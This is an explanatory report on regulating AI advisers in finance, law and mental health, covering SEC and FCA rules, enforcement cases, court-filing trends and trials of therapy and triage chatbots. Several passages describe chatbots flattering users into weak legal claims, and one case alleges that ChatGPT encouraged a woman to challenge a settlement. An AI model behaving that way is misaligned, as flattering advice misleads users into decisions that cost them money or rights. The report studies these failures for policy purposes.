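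## What does automated financial advice show about registering firms?

Financial regulators largely avoid this problem because they supervise the firm that gives the advice, whether it comes from a person or a program. "Robo-advisers" are programs that use customers' answers about their savings, plans and attitude to risk to choose a portfolio, then manage it automatically. The United States has had a special registration rule for advisers that work only online since 2002, and American firms have sold robo-advice to the public since about 2010. Law, medicine and therapy have no comparable record of automated advice.

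### Joining the American register

Large investment advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, and most small ones register with a state. An applicant to the SEC completes Form ADV, a public document that covers its owners, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. The SEC then has 45 days to register the firm or begin proceedings to refuse it. It can refuse a firm whose managers have committed fraud, for example, but it doesn't test the advice. An applicant whose software would put an 80-year-old's entire savings into technology shares could complete the form truthfully and be registered.

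The SEC requires a firm that calls itself "registered" in its client brochure to add that registration doesn't imply any particular level of skill or training. Most states make human advisers pass an exam on investments and the law, but there is no equivalent exam for software.

An investment adviser is a fiduciary, so it must act in its clients' best interest and fully disclose its conflicts. This duty comes from giving investment advice for payment, so a firm can't avoid it by not registering. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024) explains what the duty involves when a client may never speak to a person. An online adviser should generally tell clients that an algorithm will manage their money and describe the risks, and it should consider making these disclosures before they sign up.

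Registration makes the duty easier to enforce, because the SEC knows the firm exists and can inspect its records. Around 2020, the SEC examined about 15% of its registered advisers each year and chose them mainly by risk, so a firm that seemed low-risk could go many years without an examination.

### Advisers that exist only online

A small adviser normally registers with the states where it has clients. Because a website can attract clients from anywhere, a small firm advising online might have needed as many as 29 state registrations under the rules in 2002. A rule adopted that year lets such a firm register once, with the SEC, if software provides the advice through an interactive website, using information that each client enters.

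In June 2023, 261 of the 15,391 SEC-registered advisers relied on this rule, and they managed only about $1.09 billion of the $114 trillion total. The best-known robo-advisers are big enough to register in the ordinary way. But the firms that rely on the rule are a useful test of registration, because anyone with a web browser could check whether they met some of its conditions.

SEC staff examined a group of firms that claimed to qualify and found that nearly half did not. Some had no interactive website. Ajenifuja Investments stayed registered for more than three years without one. Strategic Options was registered from 2015 until February 2021, although it had never advised a client through an interactive website. A firm without clients can't do much harm, but it can tell prospective clients that it is registered with the SEC, which sounds like an endorsement.

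The SEC tightened the rule in 2024. The website, which can be a mobile app, must now work at all times, apart from brief outages, and serve more than one client. The SEC also removed an exception that let firms advise up to 14 clients by other means. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply, and those that no longer qualified for SEC registration had until 29 June to withdraw.

Each firm must also declare on Form ADV that it has a working website. An official could confirm this in five minutes, but the SEC expects the declaration mainly to prevent honest mistakes, since in its experience firms generally try to follow registration rules. A separate rule lets a firm register before its website exists and gives it 120 days to build and test the site and find clients.

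Other fields shouldn't copy this arrangement's limit on a firm's staff, who may fix technical problems and explain how the algorithm works but may not change its advice or add to it. One commenter on the proposal objected that human help could make automated advice more reliable. The SEC replied that it had never designed the rule for firms that combine human and automated advice, which can register in other ways. The limit is reasonable in finance, where the rule only decides which regulator is responsible. A legal or medical regulator that borrowed the wording would prohibit the human review that Garfield and the first phase of Doctronic's pilot depend on.

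### Seven years to an order against Schwab

Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser in March 2015 and advertised that it charged no advisory fee. Its portfolios held between 6% and nearly 30% of clients' money in cash. Schwab's own bank lent the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. In the disclosures that registered advisers must make, Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a disciplined method of building portfolios. But the SEC found that Schwab's internal data had shown that, in most market conditions, the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk.

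Schwab agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The misleading statements ran from March 2015 to November 2018, so the order came more than seven years after they began and about three and a half years after they ended.

Schwab's software resembled the second of the two warfarin advisers, which could work out the right answer but didn't always give it. The software could divide money competently between shares and bonds, and would probably have passed an exam on it, but Schwab had designed it partly around the company's own income. The public disclosures didn't expose this conflict because Schwab wrote them. They did later allow the SEC to compare what Schwab had told clients with Schwab's own data.

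The SEC has also acted over ordinary software faults. In April 2023 another robo-adviser, Betterment, agreed to pay $9 million over a service that sells losing investments to reduce clients' tax bills. Between 2016 and 2019, Betterment had misdescribed how the service worked, and coding errors had stopped it from working properly for some clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax savings. Few clients would have noticed or sued over an average loss of about $160 per account.

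In a smaller case, Delphia, a registered adviser, told the public from 2019 that it used clients' spending and social media data to help its AI choose investments. During an SEC examination in 2021, it admitted that it had not done so. Delphia corrected some documents but kept making similar claims until 2023. The SEC fined it $225,000 in March 2024.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that addressed conflicts like Schwab's more directly. It would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any technology that put their interests ahead of investors'. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so it still relies mainly on the general fiduciary duty and disclosure.

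### Who reads the register?

The best evidence on public misconduct records concerns human advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used BrokerCheck, a free online database, to follow US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

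About half of the advisers lost their jobs after committing misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year, often at firms with worse records. Misconduct was more common in counties with older and less educated populations. The most likely explanation is that some firms serve customers who don't check the database, and so can hire people other firms have dismissed.

The database may have deterred misconduct by many advisers who have no offences recorded in it, and the study can't measure that effect. Still, its findings are a reason not to rely on customers to check a register. Someone facing eviction within days is even less likely to search one than someone choosing where to invest a pension.

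A register of AI advisers would therefore have to be useful mainly to regulators, and Form ADV would need some changes. The form identifies a firm's owners and managers, which helps if someone closes a failing service and opens another, but it doesn't require the firm to name the language model behind its advice. If a debt charity discovered that a new model encouraged users to ignore court papers, a regulator would want to know which other organisations were using it.

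### British authorisation

In Britain, a firm needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before it can give regulated investment advice, whether through people or software. The FCA examines the firm's business model, finances and management, and approves the people in its most senior posts. This licensing involves much more scrutiny than joining the American register. But the FCA is still assessing the firm, and doesn't require the software to find suitable investments for a set of test customers.

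The FCA reviewed ten automated investment services in 2018. The firms were already authorised, but many didn't properly establish what their customers knew about investing or how much they could afford to lose. Without that information, a firm can't judge whether its portfolio is suitable for a customer.

Most of the protection comes from duties that continue after authorisation. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for its retail customers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named person for each important part of the business must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there, much as named solicitors answer for Garfield's work. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, concluded that this regime works well when AI recommends and a human decides. If an AI system moved a customer's savings between accounts every day within agreed limits, the manager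 would still be accountable but would find it harder to show that she had meaningful control.

Since April 2026, authorised firms that obtain an extra permission have been able to offer targeted support. CMS's *Targeted support* describes it as one-off, "ready-made suggestions" for groups of customers with a shared need. A pension provider could identify customers who are withdrawing money unsustainably fast and suggest a lower rate to all of them. It would not advise an individual customer on what to do about her mortgage, her husband's illness and a possible inheritance.

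That restriction makes the service much easier to check before launch, because the firm can list all its customer groups and suggestions, and a compliance officer can read every one. Nobody could do that for a chatbot that writes a new reply each time. A housing charity could use the same method for common problems, such as a landlord keeping a tenant's deposit without giving a reason.

Targeted support may take time to spread. Baxter (2025), in *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026*, gives an estimate that at least 18 million people will use it within a decade. About 9% of adults now pay for traditional advice. Royal London was one of the first firms to get permission to offer targeted support, but Panayi (2026), in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live*, reports that only 19 firms were using the FCA's pre-application support service in January.

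The FCA also helps firms try out AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments, while AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system with real customers. The first live-testing group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Scottish Widows. Neither programme is an entry control, because taking part is voluntary and firms don't have to pass anything before launching. The programmes do give the regulator experience of how the systems behave. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on both for examples of good and poor practice, but these examples add no new requirements.

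The Mills Review recommended going further by giving the FCA its own capacity to assess models, so that it doesn't have to rely on what firms and developers tell it. But the review advised against letting this become a "certification function". That caution is understandable because models change so often, but it also means the FCA could know a lot about which models give poor pensions advice without having to tell the public.

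### Chatbots without authorisation

A tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably need FCA authorisation, but the FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit. As with medical devices and Vermont's therapy ban, a product described in more modest terms faces fewer rules. Authorised firms complained to the Mills Review that they can't offer the personal recommendations that people already get from chatbots.

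Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's reading of the law deserves serious scrutiny, while acknowledging legal complications. The FCA's definition of a personal recommendation includes one based on the customer's circumstances, which a chatbot can easily produce after reading someone's pension statement. It is less clear whether the chatbot's owner is carrying on the business of investment advice, when the same subscription also covers recipes and homework. The Mills Review urged the FCA to examine this within three to six months, along with how people use chatbots for money decisions and what harm results.

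The FCA has so far preferred persuasion. In October 2026 its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked chatbot providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She set no deadline, and said the FCA was taking up six of the review's seven recommendations. A few days later the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said it would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The European Union's markets regulator took a similarly light approach in March 2025, when it warned investors about relying on public AI tools.

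A disclaimer could help, because many users misunderstand how they are protected. In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from an official scheme if AI advice went wrong, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. "You cannot claim compensation if this is wrong" would tell those expecting compensation something they didn't know, whereas 73% already knew that AI can be inaccurate.

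### What law and medicine could borrow

The fiduciary duty is the feature most worth copying. It applies from the first customer, stays relevant when the model changes, and covers conflicts of interest, which a knowledge exam wouldn't reveal. A company offering AI legal advice might earn a fee for referring users to a particular law firm, and a medical AI adviser might belong to a company that sells supplements. A duty to disclose such arrangements and put the user first would place little burden on an honest deployer.

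Sycophancy would be harder to police under the same duty. Schwab's conflict was documented in interest payments and internal analysis, but a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear because of how its developer trained it, without anyone at the deployer intending this or profiting directly from it. The duty would have to require deployers to look for sycophancy, for example by testing whether the advice changes when the user hopes for a particular answer.

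Inspections would also work for AI advice if firms kept suitable records. Investment advisers must keep records of their business, and an account statement shows what happened to the client's money. The nearest equivalent for AI legal or medical advice is the conversation, which may contain sensitive details such as a confession or a diagnosis. A regulator could require deployers to keep conversations for a fixed period and let inspectors read a sample with names removed.

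Compensation depends much more on the loss being measurable in money. Once the SEC knew what was wrong with Betterment's software, someone could work out what each client's tax bill should have been. But clients may not notice a financial loss at the time, even if it can be calculated later. Schwab's clients could watch their portfolios grow in a rising market without knowing that they would have earned more by holding less cash.

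It is often hard to tell whether bad legal or medical advice changed the outcome. A tenant might have lost his eviction hearing even with the defence his AI adviser missed, and a patient who gets worse after bad advice might have got worse anyway. Some advice in both fields can be checked against a clear right answer, such as a filing deadline or a maximum dose, and an inspector could search thousands of past conversations for mistakes. A regulator that copied the SEC's methods would probably catch these first, and would have more trouble detecting that an adviser had talked a user out of a claim he might have won.

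## Do more people get useful help when entry is easy?

Every control described so far would delay some AI advisers and keep others off the market. The public loses out only if those advisers would have helped. The case for easy entry therefore depends on three claims: many people lack professional help, they use AI instead, and they end up better off. The evidence of unmet need is strong, and court records show AI use growing quickly. There is much less evidence that people end up better off, and most of it is about mental health.

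### Who goes without help

NCSC cites a survey in which 66% of Americans had at least one legal problem within four years and resolved only 49% of those problems. In a 2022 study, 74% of low-income households had a legal problem, and most did not seek legal help. Creditors can win as many as 95% of debt collection cases by default. Not all of these people needed a lawyer, and some of the debtors had no defence, but those who had one could not use it without replying.

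The gap in mental health is at least as large. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al., 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level problems seek no professional help. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and waits average more than three months. Some people don't think they need treatment or would rather cope alone, so an anonymous chatbot might reach people whom hiring more therapists wouldn't.

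Medicine has shortages too, as the 22% of Utah adults without a primary care provider show.

### AI in the courts

Court filings are public, so researchers can check them for AI-generated text. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from American federal courts. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the rise. The sample includes complaints from both lawyers and people representing themselves.

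For about two decades, roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved people without lawyers. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with a long-run average of 23,210.

AI may not be the only cause of the rise in self-represented filings. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said the research doesn't prove that these litigants would have stayed out of court without AI. He pointed to rising consumer debt, and to an earlier rise in self-represented filings of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the recent rise was about 50% in two years, which seems too large for economic hardship alone to explain.

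Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in the same districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison helps rule out changes that affected everyone using those courts. It does less to rule out Tashea's explanation, because prisoners are less exposed to consumer debt. The three researchers work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, though their court data come from public records. AI probably caused much of the increase, but nobody has isolated its share.

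Conversations about money or health usually leave no such record. The therapy chatbot Woebot had about 1.5 million users before it closed in 2025, according to the blog post *Woebot (2017–2025)*. In Britain, 26% of adults trust general-purpose chatbots on money, but they may not act on the advice, or be better off financially if they do.

### Better than what?

People tend to seek help for depression when they feel worst, and many improve without treatment. If a study follows only a chatbot's users, some of the recoveries it records would have happened anyway. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, where both Hull and Zhang worked. They had no comparison group, so they could not measure how much of any improvement the chatbot caused.

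The best-known randomised trial is Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. It recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to either Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, or a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they kept access for another four. They used it for about six hours on average. After four weeks and again after eight, symptoms in all three conditions had fallen significantly more among Therabot's users than among people on the waiting list.

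Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people who used Therabot. This figure does not subtract the change among people on the waiting list, so some of the fall was probably ordinary recovery. A waiting list is also the kind of comparison that the FDA's advisory committee considered too weak, and Heinz and colleagues recommended that later trials compare Therabot with another form of help.

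A human monitored every interaction in the Therabot trial, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Therabot's results might have been worse without them.

Results from other trials are less consistent. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. The comparison groups got a self-help book, usual care or a place on a waiting list. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.4 standard deviations, which means the average user was less depressed than about two-thirds of the comparison group, but they had almost no effect on anxiety. Eight of the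 ten chatbots chose from established replies, so this evidence is mostly about an older and more predictable technology.

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that found a modest reduction in depression, but in trials too weak to establish whether generative AI caused it. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a chatbot did not show a benefit for women around the time of childbirth.

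A trial with 995 distressed university students compared AI with group therapy and a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the students who used AI scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than those in group therapy, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*. They also scored 2.15 points lower than students on the waiting list. The group therapy apparently did almost nothing for anxiety, so beating it is weak evidence that AI can match a good therapist.

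Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) compares AI with professionals more directly. People with social anxiety got feedback during internet-based treatment from either a therapist or an AI system, and their anxiety fell almost as much with AI as with a therapist. However, researchers already knew that this kind of treatment worked with a therapist's support, and the AI only had to give feedback, not devise a treatment.

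A regulator deciding whether to admit a specialised therapy chatbot should also ask whether it is better than the general-purpose chatbot people already have. Kuta and colleagues tested this with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, one group used a therapy app called ChatMind, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third group did neither. Both chatbot groups did better than the third group on one depression questionnaire, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations, but not on a second depression questionnaire or on anxiety or well-being. Neither chatbot significantly outperformed the other. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed every session, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

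The trial was too small to show that the two are equally good, because its sample size was chosen to detect a very large effect of 1.24 standard deviations. It also used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced. If larger trials with current models found the same, keeping the specialised product off the market would do people little good or harm, since they would still have the other chatbot.

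Trials of legal AI have been slower to appear. NCSC observed in 2025 that few legal AI tools had been rigorously studied. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) registers a randomised trial with tenants in Los Angeles, due to end in December 2027. The trial will measure how many tenants file an answer and how many lose by default. These would be good measures for an AI adviser too, because they record what happened to tenants rather than whether they liked the tool.

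For now, evidence of how users fare comes largely from their own accounts. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal help, found about 20 favourable outcomes for every adverse one. People who won are probably more likely to post, and people who missed a defence may never find out. Even in these posts, users reported success in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only about 26% where the opponent had one.

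### What happened to the extra lawsuits

More people are suing without a lawyer, but their chances in each case have barely changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within six months, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools spread and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled probably got money they would otherwise have gone without. The increase may be the best sign of a benefit in the federal data, though a count of settlements doesn't show what anyone received.

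In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints by people without lawyers, mainly in civil rights and other federal statutory cases. Complaints with those signs contained more legal citations but did not win more often, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has expanded access to drafting more than access to remedies.

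That conclusion compares AI-drafted complaints with other complaints, but some of the AI users would otherwise have filed nothing. A person with a modest chance in court may be better off than one who never gets there. Nearly 80% of the AI-style complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as filings rose. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The debtors and tenants who most often lose by default are defendants, and their cases are usually in state courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil litigation. The federal figures are therefore poor evidence about the people advocates of easy entry most want to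 help.

### Does cheap help displace better help?

Easy access to AI advice could hurt people if it drew them away from a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues model the choice by comparing what each option is worth after subtracting fees and effort. For example, a worker with a $7,000 claim might have a 50% chance of winning with a lawyer who charges $3,000, so hiring her is worth $500 on average. Alone, he has a 20% chance and must put in effort that he values at $1,500, so he would expect to lose $100. If AI halves the effort, going alone becomes worth $650, so he sensibly drops the lawyer even though his chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%.

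An AI that flattered him could lead him to the wrong choice. With $12,000 at stake, hiring the lawyer is worth $3,000 and going alone is worth $1,650. If a chatbot convinced him he had a 40% chance of winning alone, going alone would look worth $4,050, and choosing it would cost him $1,350 on average. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophancy may lead people to file weak claims, but didn't test this. Nippon Life alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to challenge the settlement of her disability case, as Hickey reports in *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit.

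So far there is little sign that people are abandoning lawyers in large numbers. The number of federal cases brought with lawyers has stayed roughly level, and household spending on legal services remains above its pre-pandemic trend. Some people may still have given up a lawyer, since others hiring one for the first time could offset them in these totals. The therapy trial by Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so it couldn't test whether using a chatbot leads patients to leave a therapist.

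The burden on courts is easier to see. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries (motions, orders and other events that may need someone's attention) per court in their first six months than before AI. The average self-represented case now produces about 23 entries in its first six months, up from 17. Cases aren't taking longer to finish, so courts have absorbed the extra work so far, but they can't easily add judges if it continues.

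Lawsuits by people who represent themselves also cost their opponents money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, in which self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in a year. Some of the expense comes from more workers being able to enforce their rights. The rest is waste, but we can't tell from these figures how large each share is.

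### Woebot and the cost of delay

Woebot Health shut down its chatbot on 30 June 2025. The chatbot had guided users through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy since 2017. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also thought AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

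However, Woebot had reached its users without the FDA's permission. Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* records that the agency had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's products for adults, adolescents or new mothers. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) recounts that in 2021 the FDA gave a separate product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with the agency and faster review but not permission to sell. The rules therefore didn't stop Woebot from starting, but by Darcy's account they made it too expensive to continue as a regulated treatment. A founder may prefer that explanation to a commercial one, but clinical trials and FDA review are expensive.

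How much a delay harms the public depends on what people use instead. Suppose a year's delay keeps a therapy chatbot from 100,000 people, and 5 in every 100 would have recovered with its help but not without help. If they find no other help, 5,000 fewer people recover. If they all use a general-purpose chatbot that works equally well, the delay does almost no harm. If the therapy chatbot is unsafe, the delay does some good. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood closed his AI therapy platform, Yara AI, after deciding that it was too dangerous. An estimate of the harm from delay would be too high if it counted Woebot's users but ignored Yara's.

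### What would survive a licence

Strict rules can remove useful help. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained human volunteers, none of them lawyers, to guide low-income New Yorkers through the one-page form for answering a debt claim. A federal court protected the programme from prosecution in 2022. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2025, and in March 2026 the lower court dismissed Upsolve's case. Hickey reports that the free guidance is no longer available, though Upsolve plans to appeal.

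South Carolina has allowed a programme similar to the one that New York's rules stopped. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, trains volunteers there to help tenants facing eviction. The state's Supreme Court approved the programme for a provisional three years, on condition that lawyers review the volunteers' work and the organisers share data on results.

Therabot might also keep its measured benefit if it needed a licence, since its trial already included the close supervision a regulator would probably demand. But that supervision would be hard to provide at scale. The trial's 106 Therabot users sent about 26,000 messages, and staff stepped in 28 times, roughly once per 900 messages. If a million people used it at the same rate, staff would have to monitor about 260 million messages. A licence could instead require staff to read only the conversations that software flags as dangerous.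 That would cost far less, but it would depend on a detector like Limbic's, which may miss nearly a third of risky messages.

People can draft a legal complaint with a general-purpose chatbot, so much of the current benefit in law doesn't depend on easy entry for specialised advisers. A licence that covered only purpose-built legal tools would leave both that benefit and the pressure on the courts largely in place.

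Licensing most threatens the help that small organisations provide. If a licence cost $50,000 in fees, testing and staff time, a company with 500,000 users would spend 10 cents per user, but a charity advising 500 tenants in one city would spend $100 per tenant. That may be more than the charity spends on running the tool. Services for a single local court or a less common language would probably disappear first, and a general-purpose chatbot may be a poor substitute for them.

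## What changes when one adviser's mistakes reach millions?

A fault in a small charity's AI adviser can mislead a few hundred tenants. Around 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them, 4,000 people would receive it every day. An adviser used by that many people can do more damage than any one human professional could, even if it is more accurate.

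### How often medical advice is wrong

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which three chatbots answered 150 questions about breathing problems through their ordinary websites. Respiratory physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, found major safety errors in 3.3% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 6.0% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.0% from Grok 4.1. A third of the questions described emergencies, and for those the chatbots recommended too little urgency 8%, 16% and 22% of the time, respectively. Emergencies are rarer in everyday use, so the overall error rates there may be lower.

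An earlier study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported a much more alarming figure for ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI had launched in January. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

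However, those 64 responses covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health made no such mistake in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, but the results suggest that a system can handle strokes reliably and still repeatedly fail one kind of asthma patient.

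The format of the test also affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same emergencies. The models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses in the original format, and in 50% when they answered patients' messages in their own words. But all the free-text answers counted as failures told the patient to get care the same day. In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but picked the matching letter only 4 times in 25. A regulator that set a pass mark would also have to specify the test format.

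*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 real conversations about health from chat histories donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model rated about one in five of these conversations high-risk. When it could also see what users had revealed in earlier conversations, it changed about a quarter of its safe ratings to high-risk. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone who once mentioned an eating disorder.

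The ratings measure risk, not injuries, and doctors didn't check most of them. But the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 then did better in two of the four countries. Newer models may have answered questions that older ones refused, so the trend doesn't prove that their medical knowledge was worse.

### The gap between a model and its users

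Those tests measure the advice a chatbot gives, but people also have to describe their problem and act on the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, then decided what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. The fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

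The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without the models. They were no better than that group at choosing the right level of care.

Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but most of the conditions they suggested were wrong, and users often didn't pick the right one. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

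These models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Higher exam scores wouldn't prove that they are, because neither exam questions nor AI-simulated patients predicted how real users would fare. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the gap partly to test cases in which the information is already organised, a task doctors normally do by interviewing the patient.

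The same problem probably affects legal advice. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without lawyers may start from a popular misconception and that a model may build its answer on that misconception. A tenant who asks how to use his "right to 90 days' notice" may get a polished letter based on a right he doesn't have.

### Invented cases and outdated law

Fabricated citations are the best-documented error in legal AI, partly because anyone with access to the right database can check whether a case exists. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false in the GPT-3.5 versions and 1.23% in the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but the figure rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited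 more cases, including less famous ones, which take longer to check.

An answer can also be wrong without citing an invented case. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026) reported results for 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Letting the models search the statutes raised the scores of 27 and lowered those of the other six. Even with a search tool, the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use. A regulator that checked only whether citations were real would miss mistakes in the reasoning.

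Checking that citations are real also depends on a good database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that measured rates of invented citations in the same text fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% after researchers rebuilt the database they were checking against.

False citations continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. Law360 Canada examined 111 Canadian decisions and found that people representing themselves had submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of them. More people now use AI for legal drafting, so the counts can rise even while the error rate falls.

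Changes in the law can cause a less visible error. *NitiBench+* rechecked a benchmark that its team had built on 2024 statutes and found that 2.3% of the citations were already out of date, including one to the rule on the minimum age for marriage. An AI adviser that relied on the same 2024 statutes would give the old rule to everyone who asked about it.

### Mental health and money

The clearest sign that different AI systems can err in the same way comes from mental health. In March 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested models from eight companies on 112 written cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The models rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. In 97% of all their mistakes, the models recommended care sooner than necessary. Each message contained all the relevant facts and typically ran to more than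 500 words, so people in a real crisis might get worse results.

All 23 missed emergencies came from 9 of the 28 emergency cases. Seven models from four companies missed the same case, a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. The models' answers often recognised how badly such patients had deteriorated but treated the absence of a suicide plan or violence as reassuring. When the researchers sent the same messages again, the answers hardly changed. A relative who asked twice, or tried a rival company's chatbot, might have received the same bad advice.

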